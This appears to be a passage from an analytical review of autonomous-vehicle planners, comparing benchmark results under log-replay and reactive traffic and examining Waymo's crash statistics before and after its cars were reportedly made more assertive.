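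The learned traffic seems more realistic in some respects. By Peng and colleagues' measure, its distribution of time to collision is about four times closer to the recorded distribution than that of the rule-based traffic. The recorded human drives also score much higher in the learned traffic. Part of this agreement arises because many vehicles still repeat the recording. The learned traffic may also favour learned planners, since a planner that imitates people could perform better among simulated vehicles that also imitate people.

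PLUTO's results in the unfamiliar cities also depended heavily on the traffic, which determined whether it looked much worse or much better than PDM-Closed. Its score was 36.7 when the other vehicles did not react to it and 63.0 when they did, though its collision rate hardly changed. The share of scenes in which it covered at least 20% of the distance the human driver did rose from 53% to 83% with reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the reactive vehicles left it more room.

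*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how simulated traffic affects collisions. Its simulator turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and renders camera and lidar data from the car's new positions, so it can test end-to-end planners. Four such planners drove 55 scenes from up to three slightly different starting states, for up to 12 seconds each. The study ran each drive once with log replay and once with reactive traffic, giving 656 pairs.

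With log replay, the planners had at-fault collisions in 113 runs and other collisions in 195. With reactive traffic, they had at-fault collisions in 139 runs and other collisions in 9. Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles under log replay, 98% were rear-end hits, but only 6% came within two seconds of the ego vehicle braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. Typically, the ego vehicle drove more slowly than the recorded driver had, and the replayed vehicle behind kept its original speed. Log replay therefore makes cautious driving look dangerous if a benchmark counts every collision.

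Reactive traffic reduced not-at-fault collisions for all four planners. At-fault collisions rose slightly for each, by 4 percentage points overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. *AETHER* concludes in its abstract that log replay undercounts collisions caused by the planner, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The reactive mode also adds as many as six vehicles when few others are nearby, which gives the planner more vehicles it could collide with.

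The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. Li and colleagues made a more drastic change, replacing the recorded vehicles with three that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and found a larger effect. The collision outcome for the planner UniAD changed in 52% of runs, compared with 5% when they repeated the test unchanged, and UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. They have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

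### A wider safety margin and a lower score

RAPiD is a faster version of Diffusion Planner. It produces a trajectory in two steps instead of many, generates 32 candidate trajectories, and uses a second network to pick the one with the highest expected reward. This reward lowers the weight of progress from 5 to 2, raises the weight of comfort from 2 to 5, and adds a term with a weight of 5 for keeping away from the vehicle ahead. The table compares the two planners on Val14 with reactive traffic.

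| | Diffusion Planner | RAPiD |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Time to collision | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Comfort | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| Progress | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| nuPlan score | 82.8 | 82.1 |

RAPiD did better on safety and comfort but scored lower overall. Progress accounts for 5/16 of the weight in nuPlan's score, so RAPiD's reduced progress lowered its score by about 1.6 points. Better time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort added only about 0.7. If nuPlan swapped the weights of progress and comfort, the changes in these four terms would add about 0.15 points instead of subtracting 0.95. This estimate leaves out the terms that multiply the whole score, such as collisions.

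RAPiD's safety gain is small. It avoided about nine more collisions in 1,118 scenes, a difference that could be due to chance (p about 0.4). With log replay, its overall score was 90.0, compared with 89.9 for Diffusion Planner.

RAPiD's loss of progress must have arisen before the final choice of trajectory. When RAPiD generated only one trajectory, its progress was 87.2%. Choosing the best of 32 raised progress to 88.5% and the share of scenes without a collision from 94.3% to 95.5%. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward, which could have caused it during training, but compressing the original planner into two steps could also have done so.

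The nuPlan score also leaves out computation speed. RAPiD takes 18 milliseconds to produce a plan, and Diffusion Planner takes 101. In that time, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels about 0.3 metres with RAPiD and 1.5 metres with Diffusion Planner.

### What the benchmarks cannot settle

These benchmarks include few planners that use chance constraints, contingency plans or game theory, so most comparisons between these families rely on the baselines in each developer's own paper. Exceptions include CoPlanner and two planners in the comparisons by Reddy and colleagues. GameFormer, a learned planner based on game theory, scores 11 on interPlan, and DTPP, which searches a tree of possible plans, scores 25.

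Even from these results, it is hard to tell how much the planners' underlying ideas contribute to their scores. On Val14 with reactive traffic, GameFormer scores 79.8 with its refinement step and 8.7 without it, so most of its score depends on the refinement. A fair test of game theory or contingency planning would keep the forecasts, the refinement and the cost function the same and change only how the planner accounts for other drivers.

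Combining scores from separate papers is also risky because scores for the same planner can differ widely. Diffusion Planner without refinement scores 75.3 on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic in the CoPlanner paper, but 82.8 in the comparisons by Canevaro and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues. Reddy and colleagues report 76.9 for PLUTO on Val14 with reactive traffic, while Canevaro and colleagues report 92.1. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements reported for new planners.

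nuPlan and the benchmarks built on it also give planners the positions and speeds of other road users directly. A planner that handles blurred or missing detections well gets no advantage from this ability. *AETHER* does test planners on simulated sensor data, but it covers only four end-to-end designs.

Average scores reward protection against rare disasters even less. Val14 has only 1,118 scenes, which total less than five hours of driving. Suppose a planner gives up 2% of its progress in every scene to prevent a crash that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 scenes. The lost progress lowers its score by about 0.6 points. A less cautious planner has only an 11% chance of crashing this way anywhere in Val14, and the crash would lower its average by at most 0.09 points, so the cautious planner would score lower either way.

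## What does driving on public roads show about caution and assertiveness?

Robotaxis have driven much further on public roads than planners do in these benchmarks. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo made its cars less cautious in 2025, so its record is a rough test of how more assertive driving affects safety.

### From deferential to "confidently assertive"

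Waymo's cars had a reputation for politeness. Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley called them "deferential" in *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an interview carried by WUKY. If a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the other car go first. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* quotes an extract from Bindley's article about a San Francisco resident who avoided Waymos for trips downtown and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car.

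Hesitant cars also held up other people. San Francisco officials complained that driverless cars had "interfered with traffic and transit operations", according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). The officials wanted the cars to perform better before Waymo or Cruise, which has since shut down, expanded its paid service.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

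The resident who had avoided Waymos downtown now thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. But a pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Others saw Waymos change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that the new driving style undermines the main case for self-driving cars, which is safety. The article links this style to a cat's death, a dog's injury, and a Waymo that drove through a red light into a police standoff, but gives no evidence that more assertive software caused any of these incidents.

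Waymo says that it designs its cars to obey the law, but that road rules can conflict. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck blocks a lane, and the car may have to cross a double yellow line to get past, as a careful human driver would. Crossing the line is a choice about which rule matters more, like those in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks. Moving off close behind a pedestrian is a choice about how much margin to leave. An illegal U-turn could be a similar choice, but the car may have missed the sign. Changing lanes without signalling saves no time, so it looks more like a mistake than assertiveness.

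### How Waymo compares with human drivers

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The table gives the main crash types up to June 2026. The totals, which also include less common types, are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

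| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
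| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Waymo publishes its confidence intervals only in charts, but the crash counts are enough to approximate them. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the overall reduction is about 79% to 85%. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction with an interval of about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

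The larger source of uncertainty is the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive, and leaves out freeways. It then makes three adjustments:

- It raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.
- It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.
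- It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes old cars and drunk and distracted drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's lead might look smaller against new cars with modern safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, partly addresses the concern about old cars. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

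### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoids having to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but it relies on subjective judgements and sometimes vague descriptions.

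Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The comparison is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. No other operator publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, raises it to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only about 64% below the corrected figure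 of 1.9. The years don't match exactly, but the choice of benchmark clearly has a large effect on the size of Waymo's advantage.

Robotaxis also carry fewer people who could get hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Having fewer occupants can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too.

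### Before and after the change

Neither comparison isolates driving style. Teoh and colleagues' data end before the reported change, and Waymo combines data from all its software versions. However, an earlier version of Waymo's safety page gives totals up to September 2025, so subtracting them from the June 2026 totals gives approximate figures for the nine months in between.

| | Up to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
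|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 127.2 million | 144.2 million |
| Injury crashes | 94 | 89 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.97 | 3.60 |
| Reduction against the benchmark | 81% | 83% |
| Serious-injury crashes, with the number expected from human drivers | 3 (30) | 0 (28) |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 44 | 44 |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists | 15 | 9 |

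Waymo's injury-crash rate fell by about 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. Relative to the human benchmark, the rate fell by about 8%, with an interval from a 31% fall to a 23% rise. The data therefore show no large increase in injury crashes during the more assertive period, although a small increase is possible. The count of zero serious injuries may also rise, since Waymo leaves a case out until it obtains the police report.

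Waymo's crash figures don't show that assertive driving is safer. In San Francisco, its injury-crash rate fell from 0.88 to about 0.48 per million miles, but the human benchmark also fell, from 7.91 to about 5.6. The cars may have driven more on safer streets, or Waymo may have revised the benchmark, as it sometimes does. Also, only the later totals include Atlanta.

Other things changed at the same time. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, in November 2025. Software updates that make a car more assertive may also improve its perception or predictions. The dividing date is also imprecise, because one witness described two Waymos zigzagging between lanes in September 2025, before the later period began.

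In June 2026, Waymo stressed the "consistency of safety performance" as its service grew, in a statement that CleanTechnica quotes. But Waymo's main figures are running totals, so they change slowly even if recent driving gets better or worse. Reliably detecting a 20% fall in the injury-crash rate would take nearly 500 million miles in each period compared, even if nothing else changed.

A better test would run two versions of the software, differing only in assertiveness, on the same streets during the same weeks. Waymo could then compare their hard braking, near misses and travel times, which would give two points on a trade-off curve between safety and progress. Waymo's safety page has no such comparison.

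### Does hesitation cause crashes?

In 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to correct unexpected hard braking. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell whether its vehicles had these crashes more often than human drivers.

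Per mile, Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers. These crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about 17% of those expected from human drivers, because Waymo has reduced most other types of crash much more. The higher share is therefore not by itself evidence that other drivers often run into hesitant Waymos.

Teoh and colleagues distinguish between hitting another vehicle and being hit, which Waymo's figures do not. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos hit another vehicle from behind twice, while other drivers hit Waymos from behind 13 times. For human drivers the two rates are equal, because every such crash involves one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Waymo's rate of hitting others was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit was 40% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

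So even when Waymos had a reputation for caution, other drivers don't seem to have hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Some of the 13 crashes may still have followed unnecessary braking. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes of all types, but this alone doesn't show whether it had stopped at a red light or for no reason. There is also no good evidence that the assertive style helped, because the fall in front-to-rear injury crashes from 0.35 to 0.31 per million miles could easily be due to chance.

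Crash data also don't measure how long a car delays other people, which is the problem Waymo says it wanted to solve. In March 2026, a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report to the federal government. A more assertive car could therefore save other people a great deal of time without improving its crash record.

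### When the car misreads the scene

Some incidents that look reckless may have little to do with how much risk the planner accepts. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses, entering an active crime scene and driving into floodwater. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after an NHTSA inquiry into the school-bus incidents.

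A planner can weigh only the risks that the rest of the system represents. If the software doesn't recognise that a bus's flashing lights require traffic to stop, the planner may treat the road as clear. Raising the penalty for a collision or the level of conditional value at risk (CVaR) would then make little difference. If the software does recognise the lights but proceeds because no child is in view, the fault is that it gives the rule too little priority.

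Closed freeway lanes caused a similar problem in late 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Regulators faulted the cars for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a criticism of both perception and planning.

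Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November, and that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo also recalled more than 4,400 cars for problems at closed lanes and at intersections where people direct traffic.

One incident shows how assertiveness can make a recognition failure worse. On November 6, police were holding back traffic on a California freeway while they cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a Waymo looked for a way around the stopped cars, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. Looking for a way past is useful behind a double-parked truck but dangerous when police have stopped traffic. A more passive car might have stayed in line even if it had not recognized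 the police stop either.

These freeway incidents do not affect the crash comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets and ends in June 2026.
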